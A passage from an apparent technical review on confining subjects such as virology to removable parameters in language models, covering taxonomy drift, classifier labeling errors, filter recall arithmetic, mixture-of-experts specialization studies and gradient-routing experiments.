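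Suppose a developer had trained a model in 1950 with one module per Dewey class. The model would have learned about eugenics in its biology module, and that knowledge would have stayed there when the editors moved the subject to social science. If the developer then trained the model further using the new labels, the newer texts would have updated the social science module. Switching off that module would remove the newer material but leave the older material in biology. Reusing the old eugenics number for botany would be worse. If the developer identified modules by class number, botany texts would update parameters that already held eugenics, and nobody could then remove one subject without damaging the other.

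Merging two categories is easier to handle than splitting one. After a merger, the developer can switch the two modules on and off together. When a category splits, its single module contains both halves with no record of which parameters belong to which, so the only sure remedy is to train that part of the model again. This is a reason to start with narrow categories, although indexers agree least on those. A developer could instead freeze the taxonomy when training starts. The labels would then remain consistent with the model, but they would gradually stop matching what users and regulators mean by the same words.

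### Labels from classifiers

Developers use classifiers to label modern training corpora because labeling them by hand would cost too much. Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, cite an estimate of about $10 per article for human indexing. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, report an average of 1,650 tokens per document in Dolma 3, a public training corpus. At that average, a corpus of a trillion tokens would hold about 600 million documents, and professional indexing would cost around $6 billion.

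MEDLINE has made the same change. Since April 2022, software has indexed every article first, and people have reviewed only some of the results. Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, a team of librarians, checked 711 clinical records from February and March 2023. Two of them read each title and abstract and wrote down the main concepts before looking at the software's headings. The headings were deficient in 47% of the records, and in 43% an important concept had no heading. The software filed an article on chronic urticaria, a skin condition, under copper, probably because the abstract abbreviated the condition to "CU", and an article on cauliflower-shaped warts under the cabbage family.

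The library replaced that algorithm with a machine-learning system in April 2024, so the percentages describe a program no longer in use. The distinction between the two kinds of error still matters because they harm a modular model in different ways. If a virology paper is wrongly labeled as being about copper, the copper module learns some virology. If the paper lacks a virology label, nothing directs what the model learns from it to the virology module.

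WebOrganizer (Wettig and colleagues, 2025) is a classification for training data with two facets, the topic of a web page and its format. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses its 24 topics and describes how the topic classifier was trained. Wettig and colleagues first trained it on a million pages labelled by a small language model, then on 80,000 labels from a much larger one, Llama 3.1 405B. No step relies on people labelling pages one by one, so if the large model separates health from science in an odd way, the classifier will tend to do the same.

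The topics are also broad. "Science & Technology" includes physics, chemistry, biology, environmental science, mathematics, statistics and biotechnology, while "Health" includes medicine and veterinary science. The paper on vaccine manufacture could go under either topic, and so could most of virology. WebOrganizer's topics are suitable for adjusting the mixture of web text in a corpus, but they are much too coarse for removing a single hazardous field.

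Li and colleagues used 49 labels: 24 topics for English text, the same 24 for Chinese text, and one for a separate collection of mathematics pages. Even within English, a page on probability gets the mathematics label if it came from the mathematics collection, but probably gets "Science & Technology" if it came from the general web collection. This did no obvious harm in their experiment, which used the labels to make experts more varied and never tried to remove a subject. In a model with removable modules, the same labels would store probability in two modules.

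A filter for hazardous material has a narrower task, since it only has to decide whether a document belongs to one category. Its recall is the share of hazardous documents that it catches, and its precision is the share of the documents it flags that are hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) built a filter to keep hazardous biology out of a model's training data and reported 98% recall and 44% precision.

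In a set of a million documents, of which 10,000 (1%) are hazardous, a filter with those error rates catches 9,800 hazardous documents and misses 200. It flags 9,800 / 0.44 ≈ 22,300 documents in total, so about 12,500 of them are harmless. This is tolerable for data filtering, because the developer loses little more than 1% of the harmless text. It is a much bigger problem for a modular model. If the developer sends every flagged document to a hazardous-biology module, 56% of the module's training documents are harmless, and switching the module off may remove some of what the model learned from them. These documents are also unlikely to be a random sample of the harmless text. Many will be about ordinary biology, which the developer most wants the model to keep.

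Precision also depends on how rare the category is. The filter in this example wrongly flags about 1.3% of harmless documents. If only one document in a thousand were hazardous, then in a million documents the filter would catch 980 of the 1,000 hazardous ones but also flag about 12,600 harmless ones. Its precision would fall to roughly 7%. Precision measured on a test set rich in hazardous documents can therefore be much higher than the filter's precision on the open web.

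### Document labels and token labels

All the labels so far apply to whole documents. A virology label on the vaccine paper therefore also covers its statistics, words like "the" and "however", numbers, punctuation and authors' names, and the virology module trains on all of them.

Falke and colleagues, at Amazon, ran into this problem while looking for data to compare routing methods for mixture-of-experts models. They needed text with domains so distinct that they could say which expert should receive each token. Because the domains in an ordinary training corpus are unclear, they chose Wikipedia articles in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic, which are mostly written in different scripts.

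They then trained a small classifier to identify each token's language from the token alone. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The errors were largely on tokens that occur in every language, such as digits, punctuation and some names. When the researchers also gave the classifier the surrounding tokens, its accuracy was nearly perfect.

The first result means that many tokens carry little information about their language by themselves. The second means that a document's language is easy to recognize, even from a generic token, as long as nearby text reveals it. A correct document label can still be a poor guide to what a model will learn from a particular token.

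Falke and colleagues also reserved 4 of a model's 32 experts for each language and varied how many tokens had to go to their own language's experts. The rest could go to any expert. The model had the lowest loss when they confined about half of the tokens, choosing those whose language the classifier had identified most confidently. It had the highest loss when they confined every token, even compared with letting the router learn its own assignments.

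The model had only 270 million parameters and a single MoE layer, and the test measured only how well it predicted text, not whether anyone could remove a language from it. Even so, the result raises doubts about any scheme that uses document labels alone, because languages in different scripts should be much easier to separate than academic subjects. German and Thai share few tokens, whereas virology and immunology share most of their vocabulary. The share of tokens worth tying to one subject could well be lower than half, though an experiment on languages can't establish the figure for subjects.

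In a deeper version of the model, with eight layers, the separation also varied from layer to layer. Falke and colleagues measured it by routing purity. For each expert, they calculated the share of the language-specific tokens it received that came from the most common language among them, then averaged this share over all the experts. Purity was low in the first MoE layer and highest in the last. A plausible explanation is that the early layers have combined each token with little of its context, so the router's input is still close to the isolated token, which was hard to classify by language.

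### How much text a filter misses

Recall figures such as 98% sound high, but training corpora are very large. If a corpus has *N* tokens, a share *s* of them concerns the subject, and the filter has recall *r*, then the amount of text on the subject that remains unlabelled is

residue = *N* × *s* × (1 − *r*)

If 1% of a trillion-token corpus is on the subject, that is 10 billion tokens. A filter with 98% recall leaves 200 million of them unlabelled, or about 120,000 documents of average length. A filter with 90% recall leaves a billion unlabelled. Reducing the unlabelled text to 10 million tokens, or about 6,000 documents, would require 99.9% recall. To raise recall, a developer usually has to accept more false alarms.

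A second filter with the same recall would reduce the 200 million tokens to 4 million if the two filters made their mistakes independently. Their mistakes would probably be correlated, because both would tend to miss documents that avoid the field's usual vocabulary or are in a language neither handles well. For the same reason, the residue will contain a disproportionate number of borderline documents, such as a paper on vaccine manufacture that reads like chemical engineering. How much the residue matters also depends on how well absorption works.

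The estimate assumes that the labels used to measure recall were correct. Human indexers missed about 3% of randomized trials, which are easier to recognize than hazardous biology. If the people who labelled the test set also missed 3% of the subject, and the filter missed those same documents, the filter's true recall would be 0.97 × 0.98, or about 95%. About 490 million tokens would then remain instead of 200 million, but the developer would still measure recall as 98%.

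## Where ordinary mixture-of-experts models put different subjects

Nobody tells the router in an ordinary mixture-of-experts (MoE) model to sort text by subject, so how it routes text is evidence of how knowledge divides without an imposed taxonomy. Researchers still disagree about how closely the routing follows subjects.

### Counting where labelled text goes

The oldest method is to run text from known sources, such as GitHub code and PubMed papers, through the model and count which experts the router picks for each token. An expert that receives mostly PubMed tokens looks like a medical expert.

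Studies of expert routing published in 2024 gave conflicting results. "Mixtral of Experts" found no obvious link between experts and topics in a model with eight experts per layer, which it called surprising, and concluded that the router followed syntax more closely. "OpenMoE" found that routing depended largely on the identity of the token. "OLMoE" reported that experts in a model with 64 per layer had clear preferences for particular domains.

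Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, repeated Mixtral's count on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer. They used about 10 million tokens from 16 subsets of the Pile, a public corpus of scientific, legal, web and programming text. For each expert *E* and subset *u* they calculated

preference = *p*(*u* | *E*) / *p*(*u*)

An expert's preference for a subset is the subset's share of the tokens the expert receives, divided by its share of all tokens. A preference of 1 means that the expert receives the subset's tokens in proportion to the subset's size. If the 16 subsets were equally large and each expert served only one, its preference would be 16 for that subset and 0 for the other 15. Most values were close to 1 in early, middle and late layers. Some experts had a strong preference, for example for GitHub code, but they were exceptions.

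In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give four reasons to distrust such counts, whatever the result. The analyst chooses the categories, so a count can only measure how closely the routing matches them. A handful of broad labels, such as code and mathematics, also cannot show how a hundred experts divide the work within each. The labels apply to whole documents, but the router chooses experts for each token. A mathematics problem about a train journey contains a good deal of ordinary storytelling, yet every token in it counts as mathematics. Finally, a count treats all chosen experts equally, whatever weight the router gives them. In one layer that Zhuo and colleagues examined, the router gave its first choice an average weight of 0.231 and its eighth choice 0.074.

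The complaint about preset categories matters less here. A developer who plans to impose a subject taxonomy wants to know whether the model's own division matches it, and in gpt-oss-20b the two mostly don't match. The other complaints are more serious because the problems they describe could hide a real division. A model might have one expert for anatomy and another for drug names, but the commas and function words in every document would still pull all the preferences towards 1.

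### What leads the router to an expert

Lasy and colleagues then looked at much smaller units. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. The one for gpt-oss-20b has 131,072 features, with about 64 or 128 active per token. Because the autoencoder has to rebuild the activity from so few features, each one tends to stand for a single recognizable thing, such as words for injuries or the names of electronic components. Nobody chooses the features in advance, and a language model describes each one afterwards using the passages in which it is most active.

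With thousands of features and only 32 experts per layer, each expert must handle many features. Lasy and colleagues describe two hypotheses about which features share an expert. Under the domain specialization hypothesis, an expert's features are closely related, so one expert might cover anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. Under the superposed specialization hypothesis, an expert handles unrelated features. The second name comes from superposition, in which neural networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by using the same neurons for several concepts.

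To compare the two hypotheses, the researchers estimated how much each feature raised an expert's score relative to the score needed for selection. For each expert, they kept the 20 features that most distinguished the tokens it received from those it did not. They grouped the features' descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters and counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features fell into.

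If every expert had a single subject, its 20 features would all come from one cluster. Twenty features drawn at random from 50 equally large clusters would cover an average of 50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6 clusters. In the deepest layer tested of each model, the measured average was 11.3 clusters for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE.

These averages are nearer to chance than to a single subject, but a count of 1 is a strict standard. Thirty-two experts with one cluster each could not cover 50 clusters, and a good medical expert might have separate clusters for anatomy, diseases and drugs, which the measure counts the same way as three unrelated topics. However, the chance figure of 16.6 assumes equally large clusters. Unequal clusters would lower it and bring the averages closer to chance.

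The examples are more persuasive than the averages because they show experts that fit no category in a subject taxonomy. Lasy and colleagues picked one expert at random from the middle of gpt-oss-20b and found that it responded to words for bruises and other injuries, to code and legal citations, to the last syllables of brand names, and to diodes and resistors. Another expert responded both to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

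They also tested how well the active features predict the router's choices. At layer 20, a predictor limited to each token's strongest feature had an F1 score of 0.28 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). With 128 features, it reached 0.79. The router seems to respond to many small signals together, with no single one acting as a subject label.

Lasy and colleagues offer two arguments for why training would produce such mixtures, one of which concerns interference. Virology and immunology often appear in the same passage, so if a single expert handled both, their features would be active together, and features that share neurons would distort each other. Virology and cookery seldom appear together, so they can use the same neurons with little interference. Training to lower the loss should therefore favour experts that combine subjects that rarely appear together. If this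 is right, ordinary training favours separating subjects that a taxonomy would group together.

The other argument concerns load balancing. Without correction, a router tends to send nearly all tokens to a few experts, so developers add a penalty to the loss for using experts unevenly. If the penalty applies to a small batch of text that happens to be mostly virology, the router can avoid it only by spreading the virology tokens across many experts. In gpt-oss-20b, where the router picks four of 32 experts for each token, perfect balance on such a batch would mean that each expert receives an eighth of the virology tokens.

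The strength of this effect depends on how many subjects share a batch. OLMoE's developers used batches of 4 million tokens, or about 2,400 documents at 1,650 tokens each, the average in the corpus that Falke and colleagues described. Those documents presumably covered many subjects, so load balancing is a weaker explanation for OLMoE's mixed experts, unless the training software balanced smaller portions of each batch separately. OpenAI has not reported the batch size for gpt-oss-20b. Lasy and colleagues did not train any models to test either argument.

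### What each expert adds

Zhuo and colleagues asked which features each expert contributes to the layer's output, rather than which features lead the router to an expert. They studied Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers with 128 experts each and uses eight experts per token. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about a million features for each of layers 4, 30 and 46.

The method depends on a convenient piece of algebra. The layer's output is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs *u*ⱼ, each multiplied by its router weight *g*ⱼ. To find the strength of an active feature, the autoencoder multiplies this output by a fixed set of numbers *w* and adds a constant *b*. The strength therefore splits exactly into one term per expert:

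strength = *b* + Σ *g*ⱼ (*w* · *u*ⱼ)

If one expert's term is 6, another's is 2 and the rest are zero or negative, the first gets 75% of the credit for that feature on that token and the second gets 25%. The researchers averaged these shares over 1.5 billion tokens. They called an expert dominant for a feature if it supplied at least 20% of the total. An even split among 128 experts would give each about 0.8%.

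One or two experts dominate 85% to 93% of the features, depending on the layer. Uneven router weights do not explain this. At layer 30, the expert that contributed most to a feature received 51% of the credit on average, while the router's largest weight averaged 23%.

Different experts also dominate almost entirely different features. At layer 30, about 40% of expert pairs have no feature in common. This low overlap largely follows from the concentration. About 23% of the features at that layer have exactly two dominant experts. Spreading those features evenly over the 8,128 possible pairs would give each pair about 30 shared features out of roughly 18,000, or 0.16%, which is close to what Zhuo and colleagues measured. The uneven distribution of the overlap is more informative, since a tenth of the pairs account for 78% of it.

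To find out what the experts do, the researchers had GPT-5.5 describe up to 2,000 features for each expert at layer 30. GPT-5.5 then used the most common words in those descriptions to write a label of at most nine words for each expert. It sorted the 128 labels into eleven groups without being given a list of subjects.

| Group | Number of experts | Some of the experts in it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 28 | Java and Android; cybersecurity |
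| Text form | 21 | punctuation; citation metadata; numeric tables |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 20 | geometry; statistics and research methods |
| Applied science | 18 | chemistry notation; genetics and disease terms |
| Language | 8 | idioms; greetings and sign-offs |
| Culture and recreation | 7 | animals and classical arts; entertainment reviews |
| Entities and identifiers | 7 | names of official bodies; variable names |
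| Safety and advice | 5 | recipes; refusals of unsafe requests |
| Commerce | 5 | accounting and tax; product listings |
| Society and law | 5 | legal documents; political economy |
| Time and place | 4 | dates and durations; geography and weather |

Three of these groups (text form, language, and entities and identifiers) are not subjects. They contain 36 of the 128 experts, or 28%. A taxonomy of topics has no place for an expert on punctuation, so it would have to assign these 36 to subjects they don't belong to. This may also help explain why Falke and colleagues got their worst loss when they restricted every token to its own language's experts. If a model benefits from handling commas or numbers in one place, giving each language its own comma expert wastes capacity.

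Within the topical groups, some experts have a coherent speciality. GPT-5.5 classified 87% of the features sampled from one expert as related to Java development, compared with 2% of those sampled from the other experts. The corresponding figures were 78% and 2% for a geometry expert, and 59% and 7% for an expert on arithmetic and polynomials. Zhuo and colleagues report these percentages for only four experts, which they chose as illustrations.

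The experts divide less neatly by subject than the table suggests. GPT-5.5 had to put each expert in exactly one group, even if the expert fit several. At least a dozen labels name unrelated themes. One expert in the computing group covers algorithms and muscular fitness, another covers Python and Star Wars, and an expert in applied science covers mechanical engineering and plant anatomy. The autoencoder for layer 30 also did not explain a quarter of the variation in the layer's output, so the labels leave out whatever the experts do in that quarter.

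The groups differ in size, and art appears in only one label. Zhuo and colleagues suspect that the sizes follow each subject's share of the training data, but Alibaba has not published the data mixture. If so, a subject that is rare in the training data will seldom get its own expert. None of the 128 labels mentions viruses, vaccines or microbes, so a paper on vaccine manufacture would presumably use the experts for disease terms, laboratory measurement, chemistry notation, statistics, citations and punctuation.

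Experts in the same group are more likely to share features. Of the 20 pairs with the most overlap, 19 were in the same group, although only 13% of all pairs are. The exception paired an expert on algebraic typesetting, from the mathematics group, with one on chemical and algebraic notation, from applied science. Both involve notation, a cross-cutting concept that belongs to no single subject, but a subject taxonomy would put them in different modules. Over all pairs, the tendency was moderate. A random pair from the same group had more overlap than a random pair from different groups 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

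### Important neurons inside mixed experts

Each expert is a network with hundreds of neurons, so a subject could have its own neurons without having its own expert. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, a different team from Zhuo's, tested this in six models. The researchers collected nine groups of 128 documents and divided each group into two halves. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had one group of free text and one of multiple-choice questions, while code had only free text.

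Each neuron's score measures how much it added to the layer's output on a given text, based on its activation, its expert's router weight and the size of its output. The comparison uses the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each group of text. If subjects made no difference, the top neurons for medicine would overlap as much with those for code as with those for a second sample of medicine.

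The top neurons for two samples from the same group overlapped by 58–74%, depending on the model, and those for samples from different groups by 15–24%. Neurons picked at random would overlap by about 6%. In a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B with 98,304 neurons, two samples from one group share about 4,060 of their 6,144 top neurons, and samples from different groups share about 1,000, against 384 by chance. The important neurons therefore clearly depend on the subject. But different groups still share two to four times as many of them as expected by chance, which makes it difficult to remove a subject without side effects.

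The important neurons also depended on the format of the text. Averaged over the models and over four cutoffs for what counts as a top neuron, free text and multiple-choice questions on the same subject shared only 35% of their top neurons, compared with 61% for two samples of free text and 67% for two samples of multiple-choice questions. The average for all pairs of different groups was about 17%. Changing the format of medical text therefore changes many of the important neurons, though fewer than changing the subject usually does. Subject and format are separate facets of a text, as they are in library classification. A developer who used exam questions to find the neurons for medicine would miss many of the ones the model uses to write about it.

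The differences between groups might reflect vocabulary, since medical text contains more medical words. Zhou and colleagues tested this by scoring neurons only on the tokens that occurred in every sample, which numbered 6 to 11 depending on the model and made up 9–16% of the text. The overlap between groups rose (from 24% to 48% in OLMoE), so shared words explain some of the sharing. But 74% to 91% of the gap between same-group and different-group overlap remained. The same word activates different neurons in a medical passage and a mathematical one, which routing by token alone cannot explain.

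The researchers next looked for experts that held a disproportionate number of the neurons important for only one group of text. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, such experts made up 16% of the total on average and held 83% of the group's exclusive neurons. They received 40% of the router's selections for their own group of text and 14% for other groups. In Qwen1.5-MoE, an older model with 60 experts per layer, the corresponding shares of selections were 27% and 23%.

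These figures help explain the 2024 dispute. Counting expert selections would show a definite preference for subjects in Qwen3-30B-A3B but hardly any in Qwen1.5-MoE. In both models, most of a group's selections go to experts that do not specialize in it. The top neurons can depend strongly on the subject even if most of the experts containing them serve many subjects.

Zhou and colleagues also deleted the top 10% of neurons for one group at a time. Without the neurons for code, every model scored 0.4% or less on two programming tests. Deleting either set of neurons for mathematics reduced scores on a test of school mathematics to about 1% or less. Deleting 10% of neurons at random never lowered any test score by more than 16 points. The results for medicine were less clear. Scores on a test about biomedical abstracts fell by 5 to 38 points in five models and rose in the sixth, which had answered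 "maybe" to nearly every question before the deletion.

This shows that the models need those neurons, but not that other subjects can do without them. The researchers tested each damaged model only on the matching subject, and they deleted neurons that other subjects also used. A model that could no longer write coherent sentences would also fail a programming test. The experiment therefore doesn't test preservation, the requirement that switching off one subject leave the others unchanged.

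The neurons that matter also change during training. Zhou and colleagues ranked them by importance at successive points in the training of OLMoE and OpenMoE. Between neighbouring checkpoints, the ranking of whole experts was more stable than the ranking of neurons. The correlation between the first and last neuron rankings in pretraining was only 0.34 for OLMoE and 0.45 for OpenMoE. Later training to follow instructions changed the ranking much less. A map of a model's subjects made early in training would soon be out of date, even if the router still sent similar text to the same experts.

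### Narrow tasks and forced routes

Subjects may be too broad to describe how experts divide their work. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts specialize in narrow tasks. They examined every expert in 14 layers of three models. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which its output peaked highest and had a language model describe what the expert was doing. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, another continues chemical names, and a third supplies the stock phrases of patents. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

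They then gave a second model each description with ten passages that matched it and ten from other experts, and most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8. This test is fairly easy, since answering yes every time would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues retested the method on OLMoE with 15 matching passages, 85 others and a stricter judge. The method's descriptions averaged 0.31, below the 0.34 for a plain list of each expert's most common tokens. For 19% of the experts, the description was so narrow that it scored zero. Lasy and colleagues' own descriptions, which draw on up to 45 features per expert, averaged 0.60.

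This is probably because an expert's strongest examples are a poor sample of what it responds to. An expert can have its largest output on the districts of Iran and smaller outputs on hundreds of other things. Herbst and colleagues accept that some superposition of this kind probably remains, and they recommend treating their labels as tentative.

The researchers also measured specialization without descriptions. They grouped the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and compared the words each expert promotes with the average for its layer. In late layers, the experts differed from the average far more with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which the researchers take as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. Part of that increase is arithmetic, because splitting clusters into smaller ones can reveal differences but can't remove them. For example,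 an expert that promotes as many biology words as other experts in its layer, but only ones about bees, looks average until biology is split into smaller clusters.

All these studies infer an expert's role mainly from observing the model as it runs normally. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (*What MoE Routing Controls*, 2026) intervened in the routing of Qwen3-30B-A3B. In each layer, they found the expert that the router chose most often for words on a given topic. They then raised those experts' scores while the model wrote about something else. To rule out simple repetition, they selected the experts using Chinese words and measured the effect on English words.

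Forcing the model through the experts for religion made religious words about seven times as likely as forcing it through random experts did, but their probability was still under 1% and the model's output hardly changed. Of the nine topics, only religion and money had a strong effect. Law had a weak one, and the other six, including medicine, food and travel, had no reliable effect. Forcing changed the output much more for format. When the researchers sent a colon from a line of code through the experts for colons in clock times, the share of digits in the output rose from 9% to 79%. Once the model has written one digit, further digits become more likely, and the researchers suspect that words on a topic don't reinforce each other in this way.

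In a last experiment, Athmaram and colleagues compared removing one expert that the router had chosen by itself with removing a similar expert unrelated to the topic. On 64 prompts about religion, removing the religion expert lowered the probability of religious words by 0.26 percentage points more than removing the unrelated one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 points more to 0.04 points less. A test with clock times found no reliable difference either. The researchers call the result inconclusive, and the intervention was very small, since the model uses 384 experts for every token (eight in each of 48 layers) and they removed one. The result does suggest that deleting the most religious-looking expert in a layer is a poor way to remove religion from the model.

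### Why the two feature studies seem to clash

Lasy and colleagues concluded that each expert serves unrelated topics, while Zhuo and colleagues found experts for Java and geometry. Both used sparse autoencoders, and both describe their results with the word "disjoint", but they use it differently. Lasy and colleagues mean that the topics within one expert have little to do with each other, while Zhuo and colleagues mean that two experts have few features in common. Both can be true of the same model, because two experts can have few features in common even if each covers unrelated topics.

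The studies also examine different stages of the computation. The features that help the router choose an expert may not be the ones the expert strengthens. For example, the router might send an expert both C code and text about herbs, while the expert makes a large contribution only to the code. The first study would then record two topics for that expert, and the second mostly one.

The two studies also summarize experts differently. Zhuo and colleagues name an expert after the most common words in up to 2,000 descriptions, which shows its main theme but leaves out the rest. Lasy and colleagues count the clusters among 20 features, so each feature outside the main theme can add a cluster. If 87% of an expert's features concern Java, a sample of 20 would contain about 17 on Java and three on other things, and could form four clusters. For the arithmetic expert, where the main theme covers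 59% of features, the sample would contain about 12 on that theme and eight on other things, and could form up to nine clusters. That is not far from the average of 11, even though the expert has a clear main theme.

The models themselves may also differ. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer, OLMoE has 64 and gpt-oss-20b has 32, and an expert that handles fewer features can be more specialized. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which models with very many experts had more coherent ones. Nobody has applied both methods to the same layer of the same model, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the methods. Neither study found experts that were random or that matched school subjects.

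### Natural divisions and imposed ones

The mixed experts show that subjects do not separate by default, but that is not necessarily a bad sign for a developer who wants to impose a taxonomy. Ordinary training does not reward the model for keeping virology in one place, and load balancing may even penalize it. The mixtures could be one of many arrangements with nearly the same loss. Developers can change these conditions, for example by training the router on subject labels or by choosing experts for whole documents, as in EMO. To measure how much separation raises the loss, they would need to train a model under that constraint and compare it with one trained normally.

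The coherent experts are equally weak evidence that imposed modules would work, because an expert can be almost entirely about one subject and still hold only a small part of what the model knows about it. The 87% for Java measures precision, the share of the expert's features that concern Java. Removal depends on recall, the share of the model's Java knowledge that is in the expert. Recall can be roughly estimated from the figures in Zhuo and colleagues, where about 1.9% of the features sampled from the other 127 experts also concerned Java. If every expert dominates equally many features, then for every 87 Java features in the Java expert there are 127 × 1.9 ≈ 241 in the others, so the Java expert has about a quarter of the total. The same calculation gives 24% for the geometry expert and 6% for the arithmetic expert. Experts do not in fact dominate equally many features, and GPT-5.5 may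 have misclassified some of the 1.9%, so the true shares could be quite different.

That estimate covers only the experts in one layer out of 48. Every subject also uses the model's attention components, which carry information between tokens. A scheme that assigns subjects to experts would have to keep the attention components from learning the same material, and studies of experts don't measure how much those components learn. Researchers also can't run the removal test on a finished model alone, because the test needs a second model that never trained on the subject.

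## Training experiments that confine one subject to reserved parameters

The removal test requires training a second model, which is practical when the models are small. In the experiments below, researchers confined one subject to reserved parameters, deleted those parameters, and compared the result with a model trained on data filtered to remove that subject.

### How gradient routing works

Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the label to change only the backward pass, so the whole network still helps to predict every token.

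The backward pass finds the gradient at a unit *v* by adding up contributions from every unit *u* that receives *v*'s output. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a weight α:

gradient(*v*) = Σ α(*v*, *u*) × gradient(*u*) × ∂*u*/∂*v*

If every weight α is 1, training proceeds as usual. A weight of 0 blocks the gradient, and a weight between 0 and 1 weakens it. A negative weight reverses the gradient, so training makes the parameters behind that connection worse at the prediction. The developer can choose different weights for each training example, but in practice sets them for a few layers and a few classes of text. The extra computation is negligible.

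Cloud and colleagues remove a subject with a procedure they call Expand, Route, Ablate. They first add new neurons to some of the model's feed-forward layers. They then train the whole model from scratch on a forget set, whose knowledge should be removable, and a retain set, whose knowledge should stay. Tokens from the forget set update the new neurons normally, but they update the original neurons in those layers weakly, not at all, or in reverse. After training, the researchers delete the new neurons and briefly fine-tune the model on the retain set to repair the damage.

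### Removing trees from children's stories

Cloud and colleagues tested the procedure on a 28-million-parameter model, using 400,000 simple children's stories. The forget set contained every story that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland, about 20% of the total. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers.

Each token's weight depended on how typical the token was of the forget set. "Tree" never occurs in the retain set, so its weight for the original neurons was −0.75. "Bird" occurs about four times as often in the forget set as in the retain set, and its weight works out to about 0.27. "Bird" tokens therefore trained the original neurons at roughly a quarter of normal strength, which is one way to handle a word that belongs only partly to a subject.

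To imitate imperfect labelling, the researchers hid the labels of some randomly chosen forget stories and treated those stories as part of the retain set. Whenever any labels were missing, gradient routing raised the loss on forget stories more than data filtering did. The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* gives approximate figures read from the researchers' chart. With half of the labels, gradient routing raised the loss by about 0.5 nats and filtering by about 0.3. With a quarter of them, the increases were about 0.25 and 0.15.

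Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, in proportion to the amount of text routed. With complete labels, the filtered model was the hardest to retrain on the forget set.

A higher forget loss doesn't necessarily mean better removal. Cloud and colleagues published examples of how their models continued a story that began with a big oak tree. A model trained without tree stories continued in fluent English, though in one case it mistook the tree for a character ("his name was Bob"). The ablated model wrote broken sentences such as "So one day it got a yummy." A model that has never read about trees should still have its grammar. Although the ablated model's higher loss looks like success, it fails the removal test because it lost grammar too.

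### Absorption

When labels are incomplete, data filtering fails because the model trains on every forget story that the filter misses. Gradient routing uses the same incomplete labels, so its advantage over filtering needs an explanation.

Cloud and colleagues propose a mechanism called absorption, in which labelled stories first create useful features in the reserved neurons. Those features then also help predict unlabelled stories about trees. Because these predictions are already good, little error remains from which the rest of the network could learn the same thing.

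The loss determines the size of the effect. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, the gradient on that token's score is *p* − 1. If the reserved neurons raise *p* from 0.1 to 0.9, the gradient's magnitude falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so the other parameters get a ninth of the training signal for that token.

This can happen only if the reserved neurons are active when the model processes unlabelled text. In DEMix, the 2021 design by Gururangan and colleagues, each document passes through only its own domain's expert. An unlabelled tree story therefore goes to the retain expert alone, which learns about trees from it. When Cloud and colleagues deleted DEMix's forget expert, the model predicted tree stories better at every labelling level below 100%, because the remaining expert had trained on far more text.

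Absorption also extends beyond the labelled category. In a model with 303 million parameters, the researchers routed a single token, "California", to one dimension of the internal activity that passes between layers. After training, they ranked the tokens in the model's vocabulary by how closely they aligned with that dimension. Versions of "California" came first, followed by Oregon, Colorado and Texas. The researchers take this as evidence that a narrow label can capture a broader concept.

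However, the developer doesn't choose the broader concept. Massachusetts ranked above Fresno, a city in California, and Japan ranked just below Fresno. The dimension seems to represent American states and other places more than things related to California. With a virology label, whatever the model treats as similar to virology could likewise end up in the reserved parameters, even if a taxonomy puts it under another subject.

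In its largest experiment, the team used a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 virology words to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Before any repair, deleting these neurons raised the loss more on general educational text (1.94 nats) than on virology papers (1.69 nats).

After fine-tuning on about 4 million tokens of general text and only two virology documents, the model still had a loss 0.18 nats above its original level on virology, compared with 0.03 nats on general text. The virology figure was almost the same (0.17) when the researchers left out the 20 routed words, so the model had lost more than those words. Virology may have stayed damaged partly because the model had so little of it to relearn from.

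### Masking parameters instead of activations

Shilov and colleagues changed the way gradient routing blocks learning. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), addresses two problems that a single neuron can illustrate. The neuron multiplies its input *x* by a weight *w* to get its activation *h* = *wx*, and passes on *y* = *vh*. If *G* is the gradient at *y*, the backward pass computes

- *G* × *h* for the outgoing weight *v*,
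- *G* × *v* × *x* for the incoming weight *w*,
- *G* × *v* × *w* for the layers before the neuron.

Cloud and colleagues mask the gradient at the activation *h*. This stops *w* from learning, as intended, but it also blocks the gradient that would reach earlier layers through *h*, so those layers change as if they had no effect on this neuron. *v* still learns from the forget text because its gradient does not pass through *h*. The method therefore disturbs parameters it should leave alone and allows parameters that will stay in the model to learn some of the subject.

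SGTM computes all of these gradients normally, so the earlier layers still get the correct signal. It then discards the updates to *v* and *w* if the neuron belongs to the retained part. SGTM also applies the mask in every block of the network, whereas Cloud and colleagues masked only some layers.

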